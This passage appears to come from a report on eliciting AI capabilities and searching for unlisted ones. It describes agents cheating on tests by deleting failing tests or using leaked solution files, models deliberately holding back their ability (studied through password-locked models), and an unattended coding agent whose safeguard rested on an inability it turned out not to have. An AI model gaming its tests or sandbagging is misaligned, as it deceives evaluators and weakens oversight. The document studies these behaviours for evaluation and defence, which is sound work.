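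The command-line comparison shows that the gain can be large, but achieving it mostly takes skilled people's time. According to AISI, elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, so last year's scaffold may need rebuilding for this year's model. Some of the work can be automated, though this can take a lot of computing power. In one project that Riegler and colleagues describe, a program proposed changes to the scaffold and searched for seven days on 192 GPUs. Using an open-weights model, the project found ten previously unknown security flaws in a web browser, all of which the browser's vendor confirmed.

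This step can fail if the engineers overfit to the tuning tasks or build part of the answer into the scaffold. In the second case, the result is still true of the combined system, but the company shouldn't credit it to the model. Agents may also cheat by deleting a failing test, looking up the answer online or finding a solution file left in the environment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and using a second model to scan transcripts for cheating. People should then check a sample of what it flags.

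### Raising computation and the number of attempts

Larger budgets are the best-measured part of elicitation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen and Jorgensen, both of AISI, and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They used three simple techniques: raising the token limits, having the model summarise its earlier work when the conversation grew too long, and letting it submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they told the model whether each answer was correct.

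The table shows the average gains across models on those five benchmarks. Gains are in percentage points, except HealthBench's budget gain, which is in points on the benchmark's own scale.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
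| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

These are averages over models whose results differed widely, and the FrontierMath row is based on only 12 problems. Still, a tester who had only raised the token limit on SWE-Bench Pro would have concluded that further effort was pointless, even though allowing second tries added 14 points. The company's first test did not allow second tries.

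The small gains on the two software benchmarks also reflect how large their usual token limits already are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) started from a lower limit of 1 million tokens, and raising it to 10 million improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The company started at 2 million.

An agent can fail a long task simply because its token budget is too small. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. The number of tokens grew as a power of the time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so an eight-hour task needs about four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. The data varied widely, but by this estimate 2 million tokens was probably too few for most of the company's tasks, however able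 the agent was.

AISI found the same effect in its cybersecurity tests. It estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the newest models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed one simulated attack on a company network, about 20 hours' work for an expert, until the limit was at least 30 million tokens.

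Individual runs aren't very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If cost scales with tokens, one attempt at each of the company's 60 tuning tasks, at 20 million tokens per attempt, would cost around $240. Testing several limits, several attempts per task and dozens of scaffold changes can raise the total to tens of thousands of dollars.

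The best way to use a fixed budget depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget across several shorter attempts helped most with questions the model answers in text, and least when the model works in an environment where changes persist, such as a code base. The company should therefore mostly give its agent longer runs, with a chance to resubmit.

Testers also have to consider whether the model would get feedback in real use. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. An intruder gets such feedback because an attack either works or fails. The larger figure would be misleading for a lawyer who asks the model for a contract, since she has no such feedback to give it. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions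 was correct. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

More computation may also reveal no further capability. All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

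### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task. Redwood Research distinguishes it from prompting a helpful-only model because the tester fine-tunes for one particular dangerous task and can adjust any part of the model. It requires good examples, people who know how to train models, and access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. It can bring out an ability that no prompt reaches, including one that the model withholds on purpose. But the test can understate what the model could already do, because poor examples can make the model worse, or overstate it, because enough good examples will teach the model something new.

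Measurements now support the rule of thumb that an ability which appears after very little training was probably there already. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Because so few numbers can hold very little information, most of what the model needed must have already been in the other parameters.

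*Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much general information a model learns in training, using a quantity called excess description length. Roughly, the tester goes through the training examples in order and, for each correct answer, takes −log₂ of the probability the model gave it just before training on it. She adds these up, then subtracts the same sum calculated with the finished model's probabilities. The difference is the excess description length, in bits. When the model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example could unlock a large fraction of its best performance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out the theory behind the measure and formally defines the difference between eliciting an existing ability and teaching a new one. A tester still has to choose how many bits to allow before she calls the result teaching.

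Whether training uncovered an ability or taught it matters less for an envelope than it does in theory, because a misuser who could collect the same examples and run the same training could do much the same harm either way. The software company can skip this step if it has no access to the weights and nobody there plans to fine-tune the agent. The entry should then say "no further training", as it already does.

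### When to stop

Without a rule set in advance, a team that hopes for a low number will stop early and a team that enjoys building scaffolds may never stop. McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple measure of whether more tokens are still helping. Let *y*(*B*) be the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens. The gain near the limit is then

g = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1.

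Suppose the company's agent, using the new scaffold, solves 6 of the 60 tuning tasks with 10 million tokens and 9 with 20 million. The success rate rises from 10% to 15%, so g is 5 / 0.301, or about 17 points, and performance is still far from a plateau.

McFadyen and colleagues use the measure to describe results, and using it as a stopping rule takes some care. With fewer than about 330 attempts, a single new success in the last doubling puts g above 1, so a small test can meet the rule only if the last doubling adds no successes. The rule can also stop a test too early. A model that fails the 20-hour network attack at 5 million tokens and again at 10 million has a g of zero for complete solutions, though it might finish at 30 million. The company shouldn't apply the rule until the budget is plausibly large enough for a task of that length, and it can track partial progress until then.

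The budget at which performance levels off also differs between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving up to larger budgets. A limit that was adequate for an older model may therefore be too low to show what a newer one can do.

In other cases there is no plateau. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and about 8% of tasks were solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens. The tester then has to base the limit on what the matched party could spend. AISI describes a measure that Irregular proposed for this, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly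 to hopeless attempts. A sensible buyer would stop at the lowest cost per success, but that may be too early for a well-funded attacker who needs to succeed only once.

AISI also has an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough. This saves money on a given setup, but the company can't use it to decide when elicitation is finished, because a precise estimate can still understate what the model can do if the prompt is bad.

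The company's rule might give the engineers three weeks to improve the scaffold. They try 2, 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, the last being the most anyone at the company may set for a job. They stop early if three changes in a row add no success on the tuning tasks and g is below 1. Then they run the 20 final tasks once, and if performance was still rising at 20 million tokens, they record that too.

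### Experiments that hide an ability on purpose

Testers can't tell which of a model's abilities they failed to elicit. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so that they know what perfect elicitation would find.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, by default "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one. They trained the password-locked model on the strong model's answer when the password appeared at both the beginning and end of the problem, and on the weak model's answer otherwise. Of the weak examples, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." The password-locked model therefore had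 to learn one particular password rather than react to any odd sentence.

A tester who doesn't know the password sees what looks like a weak model and tries to elicit its full ability. If a locked model solves 10% of the problems without the password and 60% with it, and elicitation raises the 10% to 50%, the tester has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80%.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one kind of task could also unlock others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When they could only score the model's answers, without demonstrations, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) still often worked. These results are good evidence for including a fine-tuning step where the risk is high, and they suggest that a few expert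 demonstrations can be more useful than a long search for prompts.

The main objection is that a planted lock may be easier to remove than whatever hides an ability naturally. The researchers added the lock with a short period of fine-tuning, so the ability may still be intact, and a little more fine-tuning may be enough to remove the lock. A naturally hidden ability might instead be scattered over many skills that the model has never combined, or need a scaffold that nobody has built, and no password or single demonstration would bring it out. A model that underperformed deliberately might also resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not.

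Some natural abilities are probably easier to bring out than planted ones, because nobody trains an ordinary model to imitate a weaker one. Donoway and colleagues planted nothing and still recovered much of the gap with a tiny amount of training. But they measured recovery against what full fine-tuning could reach, so their results would not show an ability that full fine-tuning also misses. A tester therefore has good reason to distrust a method that fails to find planted abilities, but if the method finds them, she knows only that it works on abilities hidden in that way.

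### What the EU Code requires and what developers report

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing (Appendix 3.2). The appendix lists computation, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as things to adapt.

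It also sets two minimum requirements. Signatories must be able to elicit the model's capabilities as well as the misusers relevant to the risk scenario can. They must also test the model as people will use it, with equivalent scaffolding and tools, taking account of products they plan or are considering. This includes products others have built on similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

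Under Appendix 3.4, testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, and at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most tests. The Code sets no numerical test for "state of the art", though. To check whether a developer met the standard, a regulator would have to compare the developer's methods with what other skilled teams achieve on the same model.

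In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, compared eight developers' reported practices with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic reported flexible token limits, tools and scaffolds, prompts revised after studying failures, and helpful-only versions for its tests on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per task in cybersecurity and repeated attempts in its tests of AI self-improvement. It also reported custom training and scaffolds but did not specify which tests used them. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity and 50 in tests for deception. The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are "Not Mentioned".

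A developer may do work it doesn't report, and all eight have had time to report more since. Even the fuller entries mostly list techniques. A reader learns that Google DeepMind allowed 50 attempts but not how much the last 40 added, which would show whether the testing had gone far enough.

### The coding agent's second test

The software company follows its rule. After three weeks the agent has a better scaffold, with the notes file and the forced test runs, and a budget of 20 million tokens. It succeeds on three of the 20 tasks the engineers had set aside. An engineer reads all three transcripts, finds no cheating and would accept the work.

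The stated limit of fewer than 5% was for an agent with 2 million tokens per attempt, the company's scaffold at the time and the everyday prompt. The new result comes from a different setup, so it doesn't contradict the entry. The company's rule for withdrawing the entry doesn't apply either, because it requires ten successes in 100 attempts under the original conditions. The agent may well still fail almost every time with 2 million tokens.

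The new result doesn't prove that the changes helped. If they made no difference and the two sets of tasks were equally hard, all three successes in the 40 attempts would still fall in the second test about one time in nine. The engineers also changed the scaffold and the budget together, so they can't tell which one mattered. To find out, they could run the old scaffold with 20 million tokens and the new one with 2 million.

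But the company can see that it has a problem without settling any of this. It let the agent run unattended overnight because it believed the agent couldn't finish a long job alone, so an engineer would find at most half a job in the morning and could easily check it. Instead, the agent has finished three jobs that would each take an engineer more than a day. Nobody was watching while it made those changes, and the morning review was never meant for work on that scale. If the agent finishes 15% of its long jobs, running 30 a month would produce four or five finished jobs to review, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

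The safeguard was broader than the evidence for it from the start, because the entry covered only one setup and the permission let the engineers run the agent in any setup they chose. For example, they can raise the token limit by changing a line in a settings file.

The company could restrict overnight runs to the conditions in the entry, the old scaffold and 2 million tokens, but it would lose the improvement it has just paid for. It would also have to limit the total for the night, because ten attempts that each continue from the last add up to 20 million tokens. Alternatively, it could keep the new setup, add an entry for it that says "at least 3 of 20, still rising at 20 million tokens", and use safeguards that don't rely on the agent's inability. For example, an engineer could approve the work every two hours, or the agent could work on a copy of the code that it cannot release to customers.

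## How to look for abilities nobody listed

The software company tested its agent on long coding jobs because its record had an entry about them. If the law firm's record has no entry about finding security flaws, nobody at the firm has a reason to test for that ability. Better prompts and larger budgets for the existing tests won't help, because they only improve the measurements of tasks already in the record.

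Engineers who build an aircraft's control system have less trouble with unlisted abilities, because they specify what the system must do before they build it. Developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety arguments about AI should be "discovery-driven" and change as testers learn more.

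To find unlisted abilities, testers need tasks that don't come from the record or its authors. These can come from outside experts, another model, or the tested model's own earlier answers. Testers can also rate a task's demands on general scales and use the ratings to predict whether the model would succeed.

### Experts without a script

The law firm could hire a security specialist, a chemist, an accountant, a translator and a fraud investigator for five days each. It would give them the model with all its tools and ask them to find abilities the record doesn't mention. They would start with tasks from their own work, making the tasks harder whenever the model succeeds, and log every attempt, including the failures. At an assumed fee of $1,500 per person per day, this would cost $37,500.

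An early version of METR's example safety framework, a template for developers, includes "exploratory testing for unanticipated capabilities or emergent behaviors" and open-ended red-teaming, in which people probe the model as an attacker might. The participants include both experts and lay people, drawn from civil society, academia, security research and affected communities. The August version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), also commits the developer to open-ended testing, as does the November version (METR, 2025). As templates, these documents don't report what such testing has found.

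An expert's main advantage is knowing what matters. A chemist knows which step of a synthesis is hard and will notice if the model gets it right. But five specialists cover only five fields and can easily miss an ability that combines accountancy and programming. A specialist who is bad at prompting may also decide too early that the model can't do something. Another team can't repeat the search exactly, so outsiders have only the log to judge how thorough it was.

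### A model that proposes and grades the tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) automated this trial and error in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model, the "scientist", generates tasks for another, the "subject".

The archive starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random sample of the archive and writes code for a new family of tasks, including instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the code for errors and adjusts the difficulty based on how well the subject does. It then compares the new family with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. The system logs a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

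In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, including Sudoku, debugging and the interpretation of legal texts. Lu and colleagues put the cost at about $0.10 per task created. The whole run therefore cost roughly $130 if "created" covers only accepted tasks, or $500 if it covers all proposals.

Participants in an online survey then checked the results and judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Code scored the tasks that had a single correct answer, and GPT-4o judged the rest. Compared with the participants' judgments, this automatic scoring had an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that people also accepted with the share of answers people accepted that were also marked correct. A perfect match scores 1.) When the scoring was wrong, it more often passed a bad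 answer than failed a good one. Agreement was lower on the tasks people rated very difficult, which is a serious weakness for this purpose because an unlisted ability is most likely to matter on hard tasks.

The search found that GPT-4o could solve a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations. Asked to describe a solid from three views, which together imply a block with a pyramid on top, GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high, gave the total height as 5, and never mentioned the block that would account for the difference. Lu and colleagues present this as a surprising success, but a strict examiner might well mark it wrong, which is why somebody should read the transcripts.

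The choice of scientist, the model that writes the tasks, greatly affects the results. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote tasks for GPT-4o, the search accepted 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, more than twice as many tasks as it accepted with another scientist. Sonnet covered many of the same areas and added more unusual tasks, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

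Lu and colleagues' experiments used single exchanges of text, so they could not have revealed what an agent can do with tools over several hours. A scientist model that refuses harmful requests may also avoid proposing dangerous tasks, and the search would then miss the abilities that most need safeguards. The published figures come from GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.5 and Llama3-8B, all from 2024, and may not hold for current models. Lu and colleagues suggest using reasoning models in future work, both as subjects and as better scientists.

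The search also needs precautions because it runs code that nobody has reviewed. Lu and colleagues ran theirs in isolated containers without network access. They recommend using the method to supplement existing safety and capability tests rather than replace them.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

A tester who notices that a model struggles with one kind of contract clause will naturally ask about similar clauses next. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*. Despite its name, their method looks for new tasks rather than for a model's best performance on a known one.

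The tester first runs the target model on an existing set of questions with known answers, and writes a short description of what the subject area includes. A second model, the profiler, takes in the target's answers, its written reasoning and whether each answer was right. It then generates a description of a possible weakness and a new question to test for it. The system keeps the question only if the target gets it wrong, a judge model rates it as sound, and it differs enough from the others. The system then groups the surviving questions and describes each group in plain language.

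Brown and colleagues profiled five models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) in six areas: legal reasoning, forecasting, truthfulness, jailbreaking, online harassment and politeness across cultures. They found hundreds of kinds of task that models systematically failed. For example, o3-mini tended to invent facts when a prompt repeated a false claim, and to make mistakes on legal questions that relied heavily on hypotheticals.

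A better profiler, the model that writes the test questions, finds more weaknesses. GPT-4o's probability forecasts scored 0.62 on a measure of inconsistency when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions, and 0.33 when the much weaker Llama 3.1 70B did. Giving the profiler access to the target's reasoning made its legal questions harder but didn't help with politeness or, in general, with truthfulness. Questions written to make a strong model fail usually made weaker ones fail too, so a firm can reuse some of them when it tests a cheaper model.

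Most of the money goes to model calls and the starting questions. If the firm has no suitable set of questions, it must pay experts to write one. Brown and colleagues note that questions hard enough for frontier models can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

When used to check a model against its operating envelope, the method mainly finds claimed abilities that the model lacks. The law firm's record might say that the model can interpret merger agreements, and an adaptive search could show that it can't when the question contains several hypotheticals. To find unlisted abilities, the firm would have to keep the questions the model gets right instead of the ones it gets wrong, and move further from the record after each success. Brown and colleagues did not test that version. The starting questions set the direction of either search, so one that begins with contract law is unlikely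 to reach chemistry.

### Predicting success from an ability profile

With the methods above, evaluators run the model on every task they consider. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether a model would succeed on a task it had not attempted.

Eighteen rubrics rate what a task demands, each from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. Of the other two, one measures how unusual the task is, which helps detect memorised answers, and one measures how much work it involves. A question about what someone with a false belief will do might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

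Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more on some other scale. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

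To make more accurate predictions, they trained a small statistical program, called an assessor, on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored it by AUROC, which is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5.

Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the assessor scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks missing from its training data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks missing from it. A fine-tuned language model matched the assessor on familiar tasks but scored lower on the missing tasks (0.79), with a much larger drop on the missing benchmarks. For each model, the assessor took 4 seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned language model took 300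 hours on a graphics card.

The law firm could use such a profile to choose which tasks to test. The rubrics build on earlier work that rated tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases, so the firm could rate several thousand such tasks and test those on which the profile predicts success but the record has no entry. Nobody at the firm would need to suspect an ability beforehand, as long as the database includes the task. Zhou and colleagues did not try this, so the firm should also test some tasks on which the profile predicts a low chance of success, to see how many abilities it misses.

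The predictions worsened most where the firm would most need them, for reasoning models on the missing benchmarks. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues blame the narrow range of training tasks and a shortage of very hard questions. The best models succeeded fairly often even at level 5, so the data don't show where their abilities end. The battery also has few tasks that resemble an agent's work. A predicted failure is therefore weak evidence that a coding agent with a shell would fail.

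*Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of the scales, with GPT-4o as the rater, to choose smaller sets of test questions. This suggests the rubrics are practical, but it is a different use from predicting what newer models can do on unfamiliar tasks.

### Turning a finding into an entry

Suppose on the third day the law firm's security specialist gives the model some code from the firm's document system. If the model finds a flaw that would let one client read another's files and writes a request that exploits it, the firm has so far seen one success on one task.

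Someone else should first reproduce the result in a fresh session with the same prompt and tools. This matters even more for an automated search. A model with a true success rate of 10% on each of 1,330 tasks, given three attempts at each, would on average get all three right on one or two tasks by luck. The firm should also check that the flaw is not already public and that the prompt didn't reveal the answer.

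The specialist then varies the task by rewording the prompt, moving the flaw to another file, planting different flaws in other programs, and removing one tool at a time. If the model finds only the original flaw, the firm has learned about a bug in its software but little about the model. If the model finds most of the planted flaws, its ability extends beyond that one flaw, and the variations show what the ability depends on. METR's August template similarly calls for developers to rerun evaluations under different conditions, vary the prompts and the level of safeguards, and inspect the transcripts in detail.

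Next, the firm measures the success rate on new tasks. It should leave out the task that revealed the ability, since it noticed that task only because the model succeeded. If the model finds and exploits the flaw in 12 of 40 new programs, the rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 47%. The firm can then fill in the same rows as for any other entry.

The last row, on safeguards, will probably take the longest. The firm has to look for every permission it granted on the assumption that the model couldn't do this. It may have let the model read the document system's code, and let clients send files that the model opens automatically. The firm could remove the code access, move the model to an isolated copy, or fix the flaws and keep the access. It should decide whether to tell the developer, since other customers may have made the same assumption. Under METR's early template,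 developers use such findings in their risk assessments, future tests and safeguards, and share them with authorities where appropriate.

If the firm has written a safety case, it must change that too. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. They propose four reusable patterns, one of which is discovery-driven evaluation. They observe that developers keep discovering abilities and failures through testing, which changes what the safety case has to cover.

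In the law firm's case, the claim might have been that the model cannot exploit flaws in the firm's software, with a few failed attempts as evidence. The finding disproves that claim, and more failed attempts can't restore it. The firm needs a different claim, such as that the model has no route to the live document system, and different evidence, such as a test of the network restrictions. If the safety case links each claim to its evidence, the firm can quickly see which conclusions depended on the disproved claim.

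### Reporting what the search covered

A reader needs to know where the testers looked, how much effort they spent, and whether they were still finding unlisted abilities when they stopped. The statement "We conducted open-ended testing and found nothing of concern" could describe an afternoon of testing or a year of it. The law firm's report might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | What the firm reports |
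|---|---|
| Setup | September snapshot, 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Task families searched | 30, of which specialists covered 5 and an automated search covered 25 |
| Tools searched | Document search, code reader and email, one at a time |
| Combinations searched | Code reader with document search; no others |
| Not searched | Images, web access, sessions longer than an hour |
| Effort | 25 specialist-days; 4,000 automated proposals from two scientist models |
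| Share of automated proposals that were new | 31% of the first 1,000; 12% of the last 1,000 |
| Unrecorded abilities confirmed by the automated search | 6, 3, 1 and 1 in successive blocks of 1,000 proposals |
| Unrecorded abilities confirmed by the specialists | 8, of which 4 were also in the automated results |

Combinations of tools need their own row because their number grows quickly. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and testing each pair on 30 task families takes 1,350 cases, not counting combinations of three or more tools. The firm can't test them all, but it can start with the combinations its staff use.

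The report also gives the rate of new tasks, which measures how varied the search still is, separately from the rate of confirmed unrecorded abilities, which measures how often the record is wrong. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, and they conclude that the search had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. But many of those tasks were puzzles that no safeguard depends on.

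Both rates depend on the scientist model as well as the subject. Over 5,000 rounds with the same subject, 27% of GPT-4o's proposals counted as new, compared with 57% of Sonnet's. A developer could therefore report a low rate by choosing a strict novelty filter or a scientist model that proposes little that is new, so the report should describe the scientist model and the filter.

Small counts are also easy to overinterpret. The law firm's confirmed abilities fell from six in the first block to one in the last. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven between those two blocks would occur about one time in eight, so the fall is only weak evidence that the search is nearly complete.

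### The gap between an inner and an outer boundary

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, August 2026), a theoretical preprint, treats the unexplored region as something testers could measure. It starts with a fixed set of situations, a set of possible actions and a budget. A policy assigns each situation an action, or a probability for each action. The paper defines a system's real capability at that budget as the set of policies the system can carry out.

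Testers can approach this set from both sides. The inner boundary encloses the policies they have got the system to carry out, along with random mixtures of them. The outer boundary encloses everything their tests have not ruled out. The real set lies between the two. If the distance between the boundaries is at most *δ*, then for any new task with the same situations and actions, and a loss between 0 and *L*, the testers know the lowest loss the system can achieve to within

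*L* · √*a* · *δ*,

where *a* is the number of actions. With two actions, losses from 0 to 1 and a *δ* of 0.05, the uncertainty is about 0.07. Testers could continue until the gap was small enough and then stop, and the guarantee would cover tasks they had never tried.

This guarantee is stronger than any the search methods offer, but it requires stronger assumptions. The testers must write down a finite list of situations and actions in advance. Each situation must have a real chance of appearing in the tests, and the budget and tools must stay the same. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a set of policies and random mixtures of them.

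The hardest assumption to meet concerns the outer boundary. Testers can rule out an ability only if they know that the policy they elicited on each probe is within a known distance of the best the system could do, and the work on elicitation showed that they rarely know this. If a better scaffold would have raised the score, the outer boundary is in the wrong place and the guarantee fails.

The number of probes can also be enormous. With only ten situations, two actions and a *δ* of 0.05, Liu's formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁵ probes as a number guaranteed to be enough. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Liu also derives a lower bound for one class of search procedures, and halving *δ* in this example multiplies that bound by about 23.

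Liu proves a further limit for open-ended use, in the simple case of a system with one fixed policy and two actions. If ten situations make up 90% of use and many rarer ones make up the rest, the worst-case average error after ten exact probes is half of the remaining 10%, or 0.05. If no situation has a positive probability of recurring, the error stays at 0.5 after any finite number of probes, the same as with no testing. A general-purpose assistant with long, varied prompts is probably closer to the second case.

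The average is also the wrong measure for misuse. A request that makes up one in a million uses adds almost nothing to Liu's error, but an attacker can send that request on purpose. The law firm can still use the idea of two boundaries, with its reproduced findings as the inner one and its tested limits as a rough, fallible version of the outer one. The firm should record everything between them as "not searched" and shouldn't treat that as "cannot" when it sets permissions.

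### A search with no natural end

One objection is that the search for unlisted abilities never ends. A fixed test ends when the model has attempted every item, but an evaluator looking for unlisted abilities can always invent another task, add another tool or ask another expert. On this view, a requirement to search is either impossible to meet or so vague that any amount of work would satisfy it, and a regulator couldn't tell whether a developer had complied.

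An auditor can check how a search was done, even though nobody can prove that it was complete. Before the search begins, the firm declares its budget, its searchers, its rule for what counts as new, and the discovery rate at which it will stop. It logs every proposal, including those it rejects. An auditor can then recalculate the discovery rates, reread a sample of rejected tasks, and check that nobody changed the rules halfway through. She can also run a small search with a different scientist model or specialist. If that quickly turns up several new abilities, the firm stopped too early or searched too narrowly.

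A simple calculation can help the firm decide when to stop searching. If the last 300 proposals reveal no new unrecorded ability, and they are independent draws from the same source, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that source's proposals would reveal one. Proposals from a scientist that learns from its archive aren't fully independent, so the firm should treat the figure as a rough guide.

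Comparing two separate searches also gives an estimate of how many abilities both missed. The automated search confirmed 11 unrecorded abilities and the specialists confirmed 8, with 4 in common. The automated search therefore found half of the specialists' 8, and if it also found half of all unrecorded abilities, there are about 22. The two searches together found 15, so about seven remain. This assumes that the searches are independent and that every ability is equally easy to find, but both searches probably find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Repeating a search with the same scientist doesn't help much. Lu and colleagues got consistent collections of tasks when they repeated their runs, which shows that the method is stable, but the runs may all have missed the same abilities.

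The objection is still right that a falling rate is weak evidence about rare abilities. The most dangerous ability may be one that no searcher thought of, and it would not appear in the log. A regulator can require a declared budget and a second searcher, and can check that the firm used both. But if one missed ability would be enough to cause a disaster, the firm should choose a safeguard that works whether or not the model has that ability, such as keeping the model away from the live document system.

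## What a failed test shows about the model's limits

Entries on what a model cannot do are usually based on tests the model failed. For example, the software company's coding agent failed all 20 of its long jobs before the engineers improved its setup. The agent may have lacked the ability, refused, or held back. The engineers may also have given it too little help, or the test may have been faulty. Any of these could produce a score of zero, but only a lack of ability justifies a lasting entry that the model cannot do the task.

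### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What the tester would expect to see | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Failures continue across prompts, tools and budgets, and easier versions fail too | Repeat the test with more effort; try shorter tasks of the same kind |
| It had too little help | Attempts end at the token limit, or the model makes steady partial progress | Raise the limit, change the scaffold, allow second tries |
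| It refused | The transcript contains a refusal, or the model stops early | Use a version without refusals |
| It held back | The score jumps after training on one correct example | Train on the task, if the tester has access to the weights |
| The test was faulty | A skilled person fails too, or a correct answer scores zero | Have an expert do the task; give the grader a known solution |

A model can fail a test almost entirely because the testers gave it too little help. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflow flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within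 a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It also solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the limit.

Whether a failure counts against an entry depends on the entry's wording. If the coding agent fails because it runs out of tokens at 2 million, that counts against an entry about the agent with a 2-million-token budget, but it is almost no evidence about the same agent with 20 million. A failure caused by a broken grader is not evidence about the agent at either budget. The company should therefore sort its 20 transcripts by cause before it calculates anything.

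### How many failures a limit needs

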